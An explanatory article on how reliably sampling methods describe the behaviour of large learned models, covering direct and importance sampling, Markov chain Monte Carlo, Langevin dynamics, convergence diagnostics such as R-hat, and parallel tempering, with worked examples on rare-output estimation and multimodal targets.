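# How reliable is sampling for describing the behaviour of large learned models?

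## What is being sampled, and when is a Markov chain needed?

Sampling means drawing cases at random from a probability distribution and using them to describe the whole. Researchers often study large learned models this way. A learned model here is a neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, and its behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Nobody can list everything such a network might do. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token passages, and a few million draws cover almost none of them. What researchers can learn from the draws depends on the distribution they come from and on how the sampler produces them.

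A sampler's target distribution is the distribution it should draw from. In work on learned models, "sampling" is used for drawing from at least three different targets.

### Outputs, inputs and weights

One target is the set of outputs that a language model with fixed weights gives to a fixed prompt. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) took a small model trained on children's stories, gave it the same 16-token opening about an animal in a big forest each time, and studied how often the next 100 tokens are hard to read.

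Sampling can also target the inputs that trigger a given behaviour. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate how likely a random prompt is to make a model produce one particular token. The prompts come from a specified distribution, such as random strings of Spanish tokens. The model always outputs its top-scoring next token, so only the prompt is random. Part of their approach is to draw prompts that favour that token.

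The last target is the set of weight settings that fit the training data. Training produces one setting, but many others would fit about as well, and sampling them shows which features of the trained network the data determine. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) tests samplers for this purpose on networks with up to roughly 100 million weights.

### Direct sampling and its error

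Outputs are the easy case. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a whole completion x₁, …, xₖ after a prompt c is the product

p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | c, x₁) · … · p(xₖ | c, x₁, …, xₖ₋₁).

At each step, the network computes a normalised probability distribution over the next token. Drawing one token at a time therefore gives an exact sample from the distribution over whole completions, and each new run gives an independent sample. This is called direct sampling. Unlike a Markov chain, it needs no initial period to remove the influence of a starting point, and successive samples can't get stuck in one kind of output. If 2% of completions are in verse, about 2% of a large sample will be in verse, however different verse is from the rest. The samples are exact only for the generation settings in use. Changing the temperature, which sharpens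 or flattens the next-token probabilities, changes the distribution being sampled.

Direct sampling is inefficient for rare events. If an event has probability p = 1 in a million, the chance of seeing it at least once in N independent draws is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 9.5% for 100,000 draws and 95% for three million. Measuring how often the event happens takes many more draws than seeing it once. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas, 2024) shows that the variance of an average over N independent draws is the variance of a single draw divided by N. For a yes-or-no event this is p(1 − p)/N, so the standard error relative to p is about 1/√(Np). A relative error of 10% therefore needs Np = 100, or 100 million draws, and a relative error of 1% needs 10 billion.

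The formula does not depend on the length of the text or the size of the network, which is the main advantage of independent draws. But when p is far below 1/N, the estimate is nearly always zero, and as Wu and Hilton point out, one cannot tell from a zero whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. They obtained their reference values by running 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts for each model and prompt distribution. Even that many prompts yield only about four hits on average for the rarest tokens they considered, which have probability near 10⁻⁹, so the relative error is nearly 50%.

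### Drawing from somewhere else

Importance sampling is the classical remedy. The researcher draws from a different distribution q, under which the event is common, and corrects for the switch with weights. For any function f, provided q gives some probability to every case that matters,

E over p of f(x) = E over q of f(x) · p(x)/q(x),

where E stands for the average. With f equal to 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, the left-hand side is the probability of the event.

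Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas estimate the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 4, which is about 3 in 100,000. Ten thousand direct draws will probably contain no such value. They instead draw from an exponential distribution that begins at 4, so every draw exceeds 4, and give each draw a weight of at most 0.00013. Ten thousand weighted draws give a relative error of roughly 1%. Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas say direct sampling needs around a million draws for similar accuracy, but this seems too low, since a million direct draws would give about 32 values above 4 and a relative error near 18%.

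The variance of the estimate depends on the choice of q. For estimating the probability of an event A, the ideal q is the original distribution conditioned on A, which is p(x)/P(A) for cases in A and zero elsewhere. With this q the estimate has no variance, but computing q requires P(A), the number the researcher wants. The researcher can still draw exactly from the conditioned distribution by sampling from p and discarding everything outside A, but if P(A) is one in a million, each kept example takes a million draws on average.

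A tilted distribution is gentler. Choose a score s(x) that rises with the property of interest, such as a readability index, and a number λ that sets the strength of the push. Then

q(x) = p(x) · exp(λ s(x)) / Z(λ), with Z(λ) = E over p of exp(λ s(x)).

With λ = 0 this is the original distribution p, and a larger λ shifts probability towards higher scores. Of all distributions with the same average score, the tilted one is closest to p, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence (the average log ratio of the two probabilities), so its samples still look like the model's own.

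Nobody can compute Z(λ) exactly, because it averages over all 10⁴⁷⁰ possible passages x. Drawing from q one token at a time fails for the same reason. To draw the next token with the right probability, a sampler would need the average of exp(λ s) over all possible continuations of the passage, which the language model does not provide.

Tilting does not always need a chain, though. One of Wu and Hilton's methods treats each position in the prompt separately and favours tokens according to their average linear effect on the model's score for the wanted output. Each position then has its own small distribution over the vocabulary, which a computer can normalise and draw from directly. Because it scores positions one by one, this method tends to miss behaviour that depends on combinations of tokens, such as a response that occurs only when the last two tokens of the prompt match. Their other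 method tilts by the model's score for the whole prompt, so the normalising constant is again impractical to compute.

The problem is clearest for a network's weights. The posterior over weights combines a prior with how well each setting of the weights fits the data. Its normalizing constant is an integral over every possible setting, and there is no token-by-token procedure for sampling weights as there is for text.

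Importance sampling does not need the normalising constant. It draws samples from a convenient distribution q, computes each weight p(x)/q(x) up to an unknown factor, and divides by the sum of the weights, which cancels the factor. This introduces a small bias of order 1/N for N draws, which shrinks faster than the random error. High dimension is a more serious problem, because the error depends on how uneven the weights are, measured by the average squared weight divided by the square of the average weight. Sanz-Alonso and Al-Ghattas show that when target and proposal both consist of d independent coordinates, this ratio is the one-coordinate ratio raised to the power d. A ratio of 1.1 for one coordinate becomes about 13,800 for 100 coordinates. In a network with millions of parameters, a few draws would have nearly all the total weight.

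Practitioners check for this using the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared normalised weights. It equals N when all draws have equal weight and 1 when a single draw has all the weight. A low value is a useful warning, but a high value doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate, because it is calculated only from the draws already made. If no draw from q lands in some important region, the weights can still look even.

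### One step of a Markov chain

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) instead builds a random walk whose long-run distribution is the target. Each draw in the walk depends only on the one before. The target is π(x) = F(x)/Z, where a computer can evaluate F but not Z. *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms* (Roberts and Rosenthal, 2004) describes the standard construction, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, as follows. Suppose the walk is at x.

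1. Propose a new point y from a distribution g(y | x) that is easy to draw from, such as a small random change to x.
2. Compute the ratio r = F(y) g(x | y) / [F(x) g(y | x)].
3. Accept y with probability r, or with certainty if r is 1 or more. On a rejection, stay at x and record x again as the next draw.

The constant Z cancels because only a ratio of F values appears. The second factor, g(x | y)/g(y | x), corrects for proposals that are more likely in one direction than in the other. At the target distribution, the walk goes from x to y at rate π(x) g(y | x) min(1, r), which equals the smaller of π(x) g(y | x) and π(y) g(x | y). Swapping x and y doesn't change this expression, so the flow from x to y matches the flow back, and the target distribution stays the same after each step.

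For text, Dorman and colleagues propose a change by cutting the current passage at some token and generating a new ending. If the model under study generates the ending and all passages have the same length, the model's probabilities cancel and the ratio reduces to r = exp(λ[s(y) − s(x)]). Suppose λ = 0.5 and the score is a readability index on which higher means harder. A new ending that raises the index is always accepted. One that lowers it from 6 to 4 has r = e⁻¹, or about 0.37, and is accepted roughly one time in three. Accepting some lower-scoring endings keeps the walk from simply searching for the highest score.

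How well the chain explores depends heavily on the proposal. Tiny changes are nearly always accepted but barely move the chain, while large ones are mostly rejected, so the chain keeps repeating its current state. The draws are also correlated, so N of them usually carry less information than N independent ones. The early draws reflect the arbitrary starting point and are usually discarded as burn-in. Dorman and colleagues, for example, drop the first 10% of each chain. Burn-in removes the influence of a bad start if the chain has reached its long-run behaviour by then, but it can't make up for regions the chain hasn't visited.

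In return, every draw from the Markov chain counts equally, so a few heavily weighted draws cannot dominate the estimate as they can in importance sampling. The two methods also work well together. Wu and Hilton use Metropolis-Hastings to draw prompts from the tilted distribution, then reweight them to estimate a probability under the original distribution.

### Sampling weights: Langevin dynamics and SGLD

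For weights, the usual target is the tempered posterior, which Hitchcock and Hoogland write as

π(w) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−nβ Lₙ(w)).

The sign ∝ means "equal up to a constant", w is the full list of weights, φ(w) is the prior, and n is the number of training examples. Lₙ(w) is the average loss, where the loss on each example is minus the log of the probability the network gives it. Setting the inverse temperature β to 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior, and smaller values flatten the distribution. The factor n makes the distribution extremely sharp. With a million examples, β = 1 and a flat prior, two settings of the weights whose average losses differ by 0.001 differ in probability density by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰.

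To study the surroundings of one trained network w₀, the same authors use a Gaussian prior φ(w) ∝ exp(−γ‖w − w₀‖²/2), which penalises squared distance from w₀ with strength γ. This gives a localised posterior.

Blind proposals rarely lead anywhere good in millions of dimensions. Langevin dynamics uses the slope of the target instead. Its continuous version describes a particle that drifts towards higher probability while random noise jostles it, and under mild conditions the particle's long-run distribution is π. A computer takes finite steps:

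wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (ε/2) ∇log π(wₜ) + √ε ηₜ.

The index t counts steps, ε is the step size, ∇ denotes the gradient (the direction and rate of steepest increase), and ηₜ is a fresh vector of independent standard normal noise. The unknown constant disappears once more, because the gradient of a constant is zero. For the localised posterior the gradient is

∇log π(w) = −γ(w − w₀) − nβ ∇Lₙ(w),

a pull back towards the trained network plus a pull towards lower loss. Without the noise term this would be ordinary gradient descent. The scaling with ε matters: at ε = 0.0001 the factor on the gradient is 0.00005 while the noise has size 0.01, so the noise keeps the walk from simply settling at a minimum.

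One can treat such a step as a Metropolis-Hastings proposal and accept or reject it, which corrects for the finite step size. But computing the acceptance ratio requires the loss on the entire training set at every proposal. *Bayesian computation* (2015), a review of the field, notes more generally that the accept-reject step removes the need for the normalising constant but still requires evaluating the unnormalised target, which can take too much computation on large datasets.

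Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) gives up the accept-reject step and the full dataset together. At each step it replaces ∇Lₙ(w) with the average gradient over a random batch of m examples:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (ε/2) [−γ(wₜ − w₀) − (nβ/m) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(wₜ)] + √ε ηₜ,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and the sum runs over the batch. A step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training. Two sources of error enter in exchange, the finite step size and the extra noise from the choice of batch, and nothing in the algorithm removes either of them.

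The steps can even grow without bound. For example, consider a single weight with log π(w) = −w⁴ up to a constant, and ε = 0.1. Without the noise, the update sends w to w − 0.2w³. From 2 it goes to 0.4, closer to the peak at 0. From 4 it goes to −8.8, then to about 127, then past −400,000. Hitchcock and Hoogland argue that this is a real concern for neural networks, because the known convergence proofs for SGLD assume limits on how fast the gradient grows, and even a deep linear network (several weight matrices multiplied together, with no nonlinearity between them) violates those limits. They still find that SGLD recovers useful information near a trained network, and they regard explaining why as an open theoretical problem.

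### What the guarantee covers

Roberts and Rosenthal prove a general convergence theorem for chains with a proper accept-reject step. It assumes that the target is stationary for the chain, that the chain can eventually reach every region that matters from any starting point, and that it does not cycle with a fixed period. Under these conditions, from almost every start, the distribution of the nth draw approaches the target in total variation as n goes to infinity. Total variation is the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event.

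Most MCMC algorithms satisfy these conditions. However, the theorem gives no rate, so it covers both a chain that needs a thousand steps and one that needs longer than the age of the universe. In their simplest counterexample, a chain has three states, each with target probability one third, but from states 1 and 2 it can only move between those two. If it starts in either, it settles into spending half its time in each, and its output contains no sign of state 3. Real chains seldom have a complete barrier like this, but they often have something close to one. *MCMC Methods for Multi-modal Distributions* (Łatuszyński, Moores and Stumpf-Fétizon, 2025) describes how slowly ordinary chains cross the low-probability barriers between separate modes (regions of high probability).

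### Three claims a sample can support

Researchers may use samples to claim that certain things exist, that they occur in certain proportions, or that nothing important is missing, and each claim needs different evidence.

The easiest claim to establish by sampling is that an example exists. If a sampler finds a prompt that triggers an unwanted output, anyone can check it by running the prompt, regardless of whether the chain had converged or the sampler was any good.

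Proportions estimated from samples are trustworthy when the draws are independent and exact, when the importance weights are correct and not too uneven, or when a Markov chain has visited every mode often enough to estimate how much probability each one holds. A chain that has thoroughly explored only one mode gives sound proportions within that mode but may be badly wrong about the whole distribution.

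The claim that nothing important is missing is the hardest to support, and direct sampling has an advantage here. If an event never appears in N independent draws, its probability is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. For 100,000 draws, that means below 3 in 100,000. This limits how frequent the missing event can be but not how harmful it is, which matters for a model that produces billions of outputs. A Markov chain gives no such bound unless we also know how quickly it mixes, meaning how soon it stops depending on its starting point and visits all the modes in the right proportions.

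## Why do samplers get stuck between distant modes?

A Markov chain mixes slowly when its target has modes far apart and the chain moves in short steps. The simplest example is a target on a line, made of two equal bell curves with unit variance and peaks at −a and +a:

π(x) = ½ N(x; −a, 1) + ½ N(x; a, 1).

Suppose a distribution has two modes, at −a and a, each a normal curve with standard deviation 1 that holds half the probability. The density at the midpoint is about 2 exp(−a²/2) times the density at a peak. This ratio is about 2% for a = 3 and three parts in a hundred million for a = 6.

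### Short steps

Suppose a Metropolis-Hastings chain proposes moves by adding standard normal noise to its current position. These proposals are symmetric, so the acceptance ratio is the ratio of the densities. With a = 6, a chain that tries to leave the right-hand peak in steps of length one accepts the first step with probability 0.61, the second with probability 0.22 and the fifth with probability 0.01. On the way down, it always accepts a step back towards the peak. Łatuszyński and colleagues point out the same bias in any reversible chain that moves locally, since moves into a low-probability region must be rarer than moves out of it.

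Occasionally the chain jumps over the lowest part of the valley in one long step. The total chance of crossing the midpoint in a single step is about 1 in 160 for a = 3 and about 1 in 12 million for a = 6, so doubling the distance makes a crossing nearly 80,000 times rarer.

Mangoubi, Pillai and Smith (2018), in *Simple Conditions for Metastability of Continuous Markov Chains*, analyse this same chain and describe three stages. At first the chain's distribution depends strongly on where it started. It then settles into its first mode and for a very long time is almost indistinguishable from a chain whose target is that one bell curve. It spreads over both modes only after a time exponential in a², which they estimate at roughly exp(a²/2) steps, or 66 million for a = 6. This estimate seems too high, because their proof appears to overlook the long steps. The most likely crossing starts about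 a/5 short of the midpoint and lands about a/5 beyond it, so the time grows more like exp(0.4a²), which is still exponential in a².

### Long jumps

In one dimension, longer steps solve the problem. For a = 6 the peaks are 12 apart, and a proposal with standard deviation 12 that starts at one peak lands within 2 units of the other about 8% of the time. But in ten dimensions, the jump must also land within 2 units in each of the nine other coordinates. The chance of that is 13% for each one, so the chance of landing close enough in all ten is about one in a billion.

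If the locations of the modes are known, a sampler can aim its jumps at them, but the distribution of those jumps must also closely match the shape of the modes. Łatuszyński and colleagues consider a standard Gaussian target in d dimensions and jumps drawn from a Gaussian whose variance is slightly too large. If the variance is 10% too large, a chain at the centre of the mode accepts a jump with probability 1.1 to the power −d/2. This is 1 in 117 for 100 dimensions and about 1 in 5 × 10²⁰ for 1,000. Acceptance is less likely at the centre than at typical points, but in a million dimensions even the average acceptance rate is below e⁻¹¹⁰⁰.

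Aimed jumps also require a list of modes. One can search for modes by climbing the gradient from many starting points. The search finds a mode if at least one start falls in its basin of attraction, the set of points from which the climb leads to that mode. Łatuszyński and colleagues know of no satisfactory theory of how to find every basin, or of when doing so is feasible.

### Conductance

Conductance measures how narrow the worst bottleneck is. Take any region A that holds at most half the target's probability. If the chain has reached its target distribution and is currently in A, the chance that its next step leaves A is

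Φ(A) = (probability of being in A now and outside A after one step) / π(A).

The conductance Φ of the chain is the smallest value of Φ(A) over all such regions.

A small Φ(A) forces slow mixing, and the argument is short. Start the chain inside A, distributed as the target is within A. Its chance of having left A by step t is at most tΦ(A). The target puts at least half its probability outside A, so the total variation distance between the chain and its target is still at least ½ − tΦ(A). If the mixing time is the number of steps needed to bring this distance down to ¼ from any start, then

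mixing time ≥ 1 / (4Φ).

For the two-Gaussian target with a = 6, let A be the left half of the line. Then Φ(A) is about 8 × 10⁻⁸, so the mixing time is at least three million steps.

Conductance also limits how slow a reversible chain can be. The relevant quantity is the spectral gap, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the long-run rate at which the chain forgets its start: the remaining error shrinks by a factor of about (1 − gap) per step. Cheeger's inequality, which Mangoubi and colleagues use, says that

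Φ²/2 ≤ gap ≤ 2Φ.

A chain therefore forgets its starting point slowly if there is a bottleneck, and reasonably fast if there is none. Proving that a chain is fast is much harder in practice than proving that it is slow, because one must rule out every possible bad region instead of finding just one. Mangoubi and colleagues remark that even for two Gaussians on a line, they know of no simple argument that the obvious cut at zero is the worst one.

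For many targets, the conductance falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Dropping reversibility so that the chain can keep moving in one direction doesn't help. Łatuszyński and colleagues imagine a strip along the bottom of the valley between modes, thick enough that the chain can rarely jump over it in one step. In the long run, the chain spends a share of its time in the strip equal to the strip's probability. If that probability is exponentially small, visits to the strip are exponentially rare, and so are crossings.

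### Escape times for Langevin dynamics

The slope that guides Langevin dynamics to a nearby peak also pulls it back whenever noise pushes it towards a valley. Physicists describe the process with an energy V, which is low where probability is high, and a noise strength T:

dx = −∇V(x) dt + √(2T) dW,

where dW is the random push over a short time dt. The long-run density is proportional to exp(−V/T). Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews what mathematicians have proved about the average time the process takes to get from one energy minimum to another. Let x* be the starting minimum and z* the lowest pass on the way to the other one. When the noise is weak,

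average escape time ≈ C exp( [V(z*) − V(x*)] / T ).

The exponential factor is the density at the starting peak divided by the density at the pass. The prefactor C depends on the shape of the landscape. In one dimension it is 2π / √(V″(x*) |V″(z*)|), where V″ is the curvature. In higher dimensions, a broader pass shortens the wait. Mathematicians did not fully prove the multidimensional formula until 2004.

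For the two-Gaussian target with T = 1, the formula gives an average escape time of about 100 for a = 3 and about 35 million for a = 6. Each step with the step size ε from the previous section advances time by ε/2, so at ε = 0.01 the escape for a = 6 takes about seven billion steps.

Ignoring the prior, V/T equals nβ times the average loss in the tempered posterior over a network's weights. When n is a million and β = 1, a barrier where the loss is only 0.0001 higher than at the starting point multiplies the escape time by e¹⁰⁰. Tempering flattens the target because T divides the whole exponent, so doubling T reduces this factor to roughly its square root.

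Escape also comes without warning. Berglund describes it as a long series of independent attempts, each with a tiny chance of success. In the weak-noise limit, the waiting time is exponentially distributed, so the chance of still being in the first mode after s average escape times is e⁻ˢ. A run one tenth as long as the average escape time therefore has about a 90% chance of never leaving that mode. The time already spent waiting does not reduce the expected time remaining.

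Momentum can carry a moving particle uphill, but it may not help a sampler move between distant modes. *Eyring-Kramers Law for the Underdamped Langevin Process* (2025) studies the same weak-noise escape time for Langevin dynamics with momentum. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a widely used sampler, also uses momentum, which lets the chain travel far between accept-reject decisions. *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations* (Yao, Vehtari and Gelman, 2020) cites earlier theoretical work which found that even an optimally tuned version of this sampler mixes as poorly on a two-mode density as a plain random walk.

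### How many independent draws a chain is worth

When a chain mixes quickly within each mode, how often it switches between modes limits how fast it mixes overall. We can then ignore its exact position and record only which mode it is in. This leaves a chain with two states, left and right, that switches with probability s at each step.

The correlation between the chain's state now and its state t steps later is (1 − 2s)ᵗ. For correlated draws, the effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would estimate an average equally well. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, give the standard formula, where ρₜ is the correlation between draws t steps apart:

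N_eff = N / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)).

For the two-state chain the sum in brackets is (1 − 2s)/(2s), and the formula reduces to

N_eff = N s / (1 − s) ≈ N s.

So the number of effective independent draws in N steps is about the number of times the chain switches modes. With s = 0.00001, a million steps give about ten. If each mode holds half the probability, an estimate of a mode's share from such a run has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Reducing that to one percentage point requires 2,500 effective draws, or 250 million steps.

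For the two-Gaussian target, a million steps give about as much information as 6,000 independent draws at a = 3. At a = 6, a million-step run has roughly a 92% chance of never switching modes, in which case its estimate of the left mode's share is 0 or 1, depending on where it started.

A chain stuck in one mode may still contain more than 100,000 effective draws from that mode, enough to estimate its mean and width precisely. Effective sample size depends on the quantity being estimated, so the same chain can have a very large effective sample size for the mode's shape and a tiny one for the mode's share of the total probability.

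### R-hat

In practice nobody knows s, so researchers have to judge from the draws whether a chain has mixed. The most widely used diagnostic is R-hat, which compares several chains run from different starting points. Vehtari and colleagues define it as follows for M chains of N draws each and one numerical quantity of interest.

1. Compute the variance of the quantity within each chain, and average these variances to get W.
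2. Compute the mean of each chain and the variance of those M means. Multiply by N to get B.
3. Combine them into an estimate of the total variance, V⁺ = ((N − 1)/N) W + B/N.
4. R-hat is √(V⁺/W).

R-hat is close to 1 when all the chains cover the same distribution, since their means nearly coincide, and it grows with the between-chain variance B when the chains cover different regions. Vehtari and colleagues split every chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains, so that a steady drift within one chain also raises R-hat. They recommend at least four chains, an R-hat below 1.01 and a total effective sample size above 400. The older threshold of 1.1 was too loose, since R-hat can fall below it well before convergence.

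If four chains run on the two-Gaussian target with a = 6 and two start in each mode, both R-hat and the effective sample size easily detect that the chains are stuck. The chain means are near −6 and +6 while the variance within each chain is near 1, so R-hat is about 6.5. The effective sample size, when computed from all the chains together, falls to about two, since Vehtari and colleagues note that for chains stuck in different modes it is close to the number of distinct modes found.

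If all four chains start in the same mode, their means agree, R-hat is about 1.00, and 10,000 steps per chain give an effective sample size in the thousands. These results meet every recommended threshold, but the samples miss half of the distribution. If each chain is independently equally likely to start in either mode, all four start in the same one in one run out of eight.

Better versions of R-hat still have this blind spot. The traditional version misses chains that have the same mean but different spreads, and it can fail when the target has very heavy tails. Vehtari and colleagues correct both faults by replacing values with their ranks and by also testing distances from the median, but they say the improved version "can be defeated too". *On the use of a local R-hat to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (Moins, Arbel and colleagues, 2022) compares chains at individual quantiles.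 This catches some failures that other versions miss, but the paper still calls diagnosing convergence "an essentially unsolved problem".

All these diagnostics are calculated from the draws, and four chains that stay in the right-hand mode produce practically the same draws as four chains whose target has only that mode. No calculation on the draws alone can distinguish the two cases. The density values computed during sampling don't distinguish them either, because they lack the normalising constant. With that constant, one could in principle check whether the region visited contains all the probability.

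No efficient diagnostic can reliably check convergence for every chain, unless standard beliefs about computational complexity are wrong. *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel, 2010) shows this even for a diagnostic that has the chain's complete rule for taking a step and a correct upper bound on its mixing time, which is far more information than a set of draws. The diagnostic only has to distinguish a chain that is close to its target by time t from one that is still far from it at a later time ct. When the starting point is arbitrary, this problem is coNP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as certifying that a logical formula has no solution. When the starting point is given, the problem is hard for a different class of problems, which computer scientists also believe to have no efficient solution. These are worst-case results,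 so it may still be possible to prove convergence for particular chains.

A diagnostic can therefore show that chains have not converged, but it can't establish that they have. An R-hat of 6.5 shows that the chains have not all converged to the same distribution, while an R-hat of 1.00 shows only that they match on the quantity measured, in the region they have visited.

### More starting points

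Running more chains improves the odds of finding a mode, but the chance of missing it also depends on the size of its basin, the share of starting points that lead to it. If that share is 5%, twenty independently started chains all miss the mode with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. It takes 59 chains to bring the chance of a miss below 5%.

The 5% is the share of starting points, which can differ greatly from the mode's share of the target's probability. A tall, narrow mode can hold most of the probability and still have a small basin. A researcher can't work out how many chains are enough without knowing the size of the smallest basin that matters. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that, however many parallel runs they use, their own method cannot rule out a mode that every run missed.

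For the same reason, the fraction of chains that end in each mode is a poor estimate of the mode's weight. Yao and colleagues draw 30 data points from a mixture of two bell curves, with two thirds of the probability around 5 and one third around −5. They fit a model with the correct proportions and unknown centres. The posterior has one mode with the centres in the correct order and another with them swapped. Four of their eight chains get stuck in the swapped mode. If 20 of the 30 points lie near 5, that mode is 2¹⁰ (about 1,000) times less likely than the correct one, so its weight is about 0.1%, even though half the chains ended there.

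Weighting the modes correctly requires integrating the density over each one to get its total probability. Yao and colleagues avoid this integration by choosing the weights that make the combined chains predict best on held-out data. This can improve predictions, but they acknowledge that the result may not match the posterior, even with unlimited data.

### When the missing modes do not matter

Many users of sampling don't care about every mode. They want the average of some quantity f, and several modes may give the same answer. Suppose the modes a sampler missed hold a share δ of the probability. If it has weighted the modes it found correctly, then

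error in the average of f = δ × (average of f in the found modes − average of f in the missed modes).

The error is small if δ is small or if the two averages are close. In the two-Gaussian example, a chain stuck in the right-hand mode estimates the average of x² correctly, because that average is a² + 1 in both modes. But it estimates the average of x as a, when the true value is 0.

Getting stuck in one mode matters least when a known symmetry connects it to the others. Exchanging two hidden units in a neural network, along with all their connections, changes the weights but leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Chains in neural-network posteriors can therefore give different values for individual weights but matching predictions. If the prior treats the units alike, sampling one of the two arrangements is enough to predict outputs, and we can know this without sampling the other.

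The evidence is weaker when no symmetry relates the modes. Yao and colleagues argue that there is no need to capture modes with identical predictions, and they suggest adding chains until the combined predictions stop improving. At that point the latest modes found have made little difference, but the chains may still have missed a mode with a small basin and different predictions.

If f has a limited range, a small δ alone keeps the error small. When f lies between 0 and 1, missing 1% of the probability changes its average by at most 0.01. But δ can't be estimated from a stuck chain, so a bound on it has to come from elsewhere. Even a small error can matter when f measures something rare. If a harmful behaviour has a true probability of 0.5% and occurs only in a missed mode with 1% of the probability, the error is only half a percentage point, but the estimated probability is zero.

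## How far does tempering help?

Tempering flattens the target so that a chain can cross between modes, and then uses the flattened chain to help sample the original. Let F(x) be the unnormalised density and E(x) = −log F(x) the energy, so that the target is proportional to exp(−E(x)). Its flattened version at inverse temperature β, with β between 0 and 1, is

π_β(x) ∝ exp(−βE(x)).

The peaks stay roughly where they were, but the valleys become shallower. In the two-Gaussian example with a = 6, the density midway between the peaks rises from almost nothing at β = 1 to about 18% of the peak density at β = 0.1. A chain at β = 0.1 crosses easily, but its draws follow the wrong distribution. (A language model's temperature setting is different. It flattens each next-token choice separately, while tempering flattens the probability of a whole output or a whole set of weights.)

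### Parallel tempering step by step

Parallel tempering runs the original chain and several flattened ones side by side and lets them trade places. Łatuszyński and colleagues describe the standard version:

1. Choose a ladder of inverse temperatures from β = 1 down to a value near 0, and start one copy of the chain at each level.
2. Move every copy with an ordinary local sampler, such as Metropolis-Hastings, aimed at its own flattened target.
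3. Pick two neighbouring levels at random and propose that their copies exchange positions.
4. Accept or reject the swap, then go back to step 2. Only the draws at β = 1 count as samples from the target.

The swap probability follows from the Metropolis-Hastings rule. Suppose the copy at level βᵢ has energy Eᵢ and the copy at level βⱼ has energy Eⱼ. The copies are independent under their joint target, so the joint density is proportional to exp(−βᵢEᵢ − βⱼEⱼ) before the swap and exp(−βᵢEⱼ − βⱼEᵢ) after it. The proposal is symmetric, so the acceptance probability depends only on the ratio of the two:

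min(1, exp[(βᵢ − βⱼ)(Eᵢ − Eⱼ)]).

The unknown normalising constants of the two levels cancel in the acceptance probability. If the copy at β = 1 has energy 10 and the copy at β = 0.8 has energy 14, the sampler accepts the swap with probability exp(0.2 × (−4)) = e⁻⁰·⁸, or about 0.45. If the energies are reversed, the exponent is positive and the sampler always accepts.

Swaps let a stuck chain move between modes. They carry a position in the left-hand mode up to a hot level, where local moves take it across the shallow valley, and more swaps bring it down to β = 1 in the right-hand mode.

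### Why the ladder grows with dimension

Swaps between two levels succeed only if the ranges of energy at those levels overlap. For a single d-dimensional normal mode with E = ‖x‖²/2, the energy at inverse temperature β averages d/(2β) and fluctuates by about √(d/2)/β. Lowering β from 1 to 0.8 raises the average energy by d/8. In 100 dimensions the increase is 12.5 and the fluctuations are 7 to 9, so about 27% of swaps succeed. In 10,000 dimensions the increase is 1,250 but the fluctuations are only 70 to 90, so fewer than one swap in 10²⁶ succeeds.

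The gap grows in proportion to d, but the fluctuations grow only in proportion to √d, so the ratio between neighbouring levels has to shrink towards 1 like 1 + c/√d, for some constant c, to keep swaps going. In *Polynomial Mixing Times of Simulated Tempering for Mixture Targets by Conductance Decomposition*, Zhou (2025) proves that this spacing is enough for mixtures of equally shaped modes, and that much wider spacing makes tempering slow even for two equal Gaussians. The number of levels therefore has to grow like √d, up to logarithmic factors.

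The hottest level has to be hot enough for the modes to merge. For Gaussians with unit variance, Zhou's condition is β ≤ 1/(4D²), where D is the distance from the origin to the farthest centre. With a = 6, the largest β allowed is 1/144. Each bell curve then has a standard deviation of 12, which is also the distance between the peaks. A ladder from β = 1 to 1/144, with a ratio of 1 + 1/√d between neighbouring levels, has about 50 levels in 100 dimensions and about 500 in 10,000.

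Tempering with a fixed number of temperatures can fail even on an easy target. *Conditions for Rapid and Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering* (Woodard, 2007) studies the mean-field Ising model, a set of two-way switches in which every switch tends to take the same position as every other. Tempering mixes slowly on this model if the number of temperatures stays fixed as switches are added, but quickly if it grows in proportion to the number of switches.

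Longer ladders also take longer to cross. When swaps are chosen at random, a position moves back and forth between levels, and Łatuszyński and colleagues estimate that it takes about L² swap steps to get from the hot end to the cold end of a ladder with L levels. They recommend spacing the levels so that about 23% of swaps succeed. A newer scheme alternates between swapping the even-numbered and odd-numbered pairs, which cuts the travel time to about L steps if the ladder is well tuned.

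### Other ways to use the ladder

Simulated tempering uses a single copy and includes its level in the state. The chain alternates between moving x at the current level and proposing a neighbouring level for the same x. It needs less memory, but the normalising constants no longer cancel, and Bhatnagar and Randall (2015) point out in *Simulated Tempering and Swapping on Mean-Field Models* that the level moves require good approximations of them. For a normal mode in 100 dimensions, a chain that ignored the constants would spend 70,000 times as long at β = 0.8 as at β = 1.

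Tempered transitions start at β = 1, take steps at hotter and hotter levels, and then cool step by step back to β = 1. The sampler then accepts or rejects the end point as one large proposal, with a probability that depends on the energies along the way.

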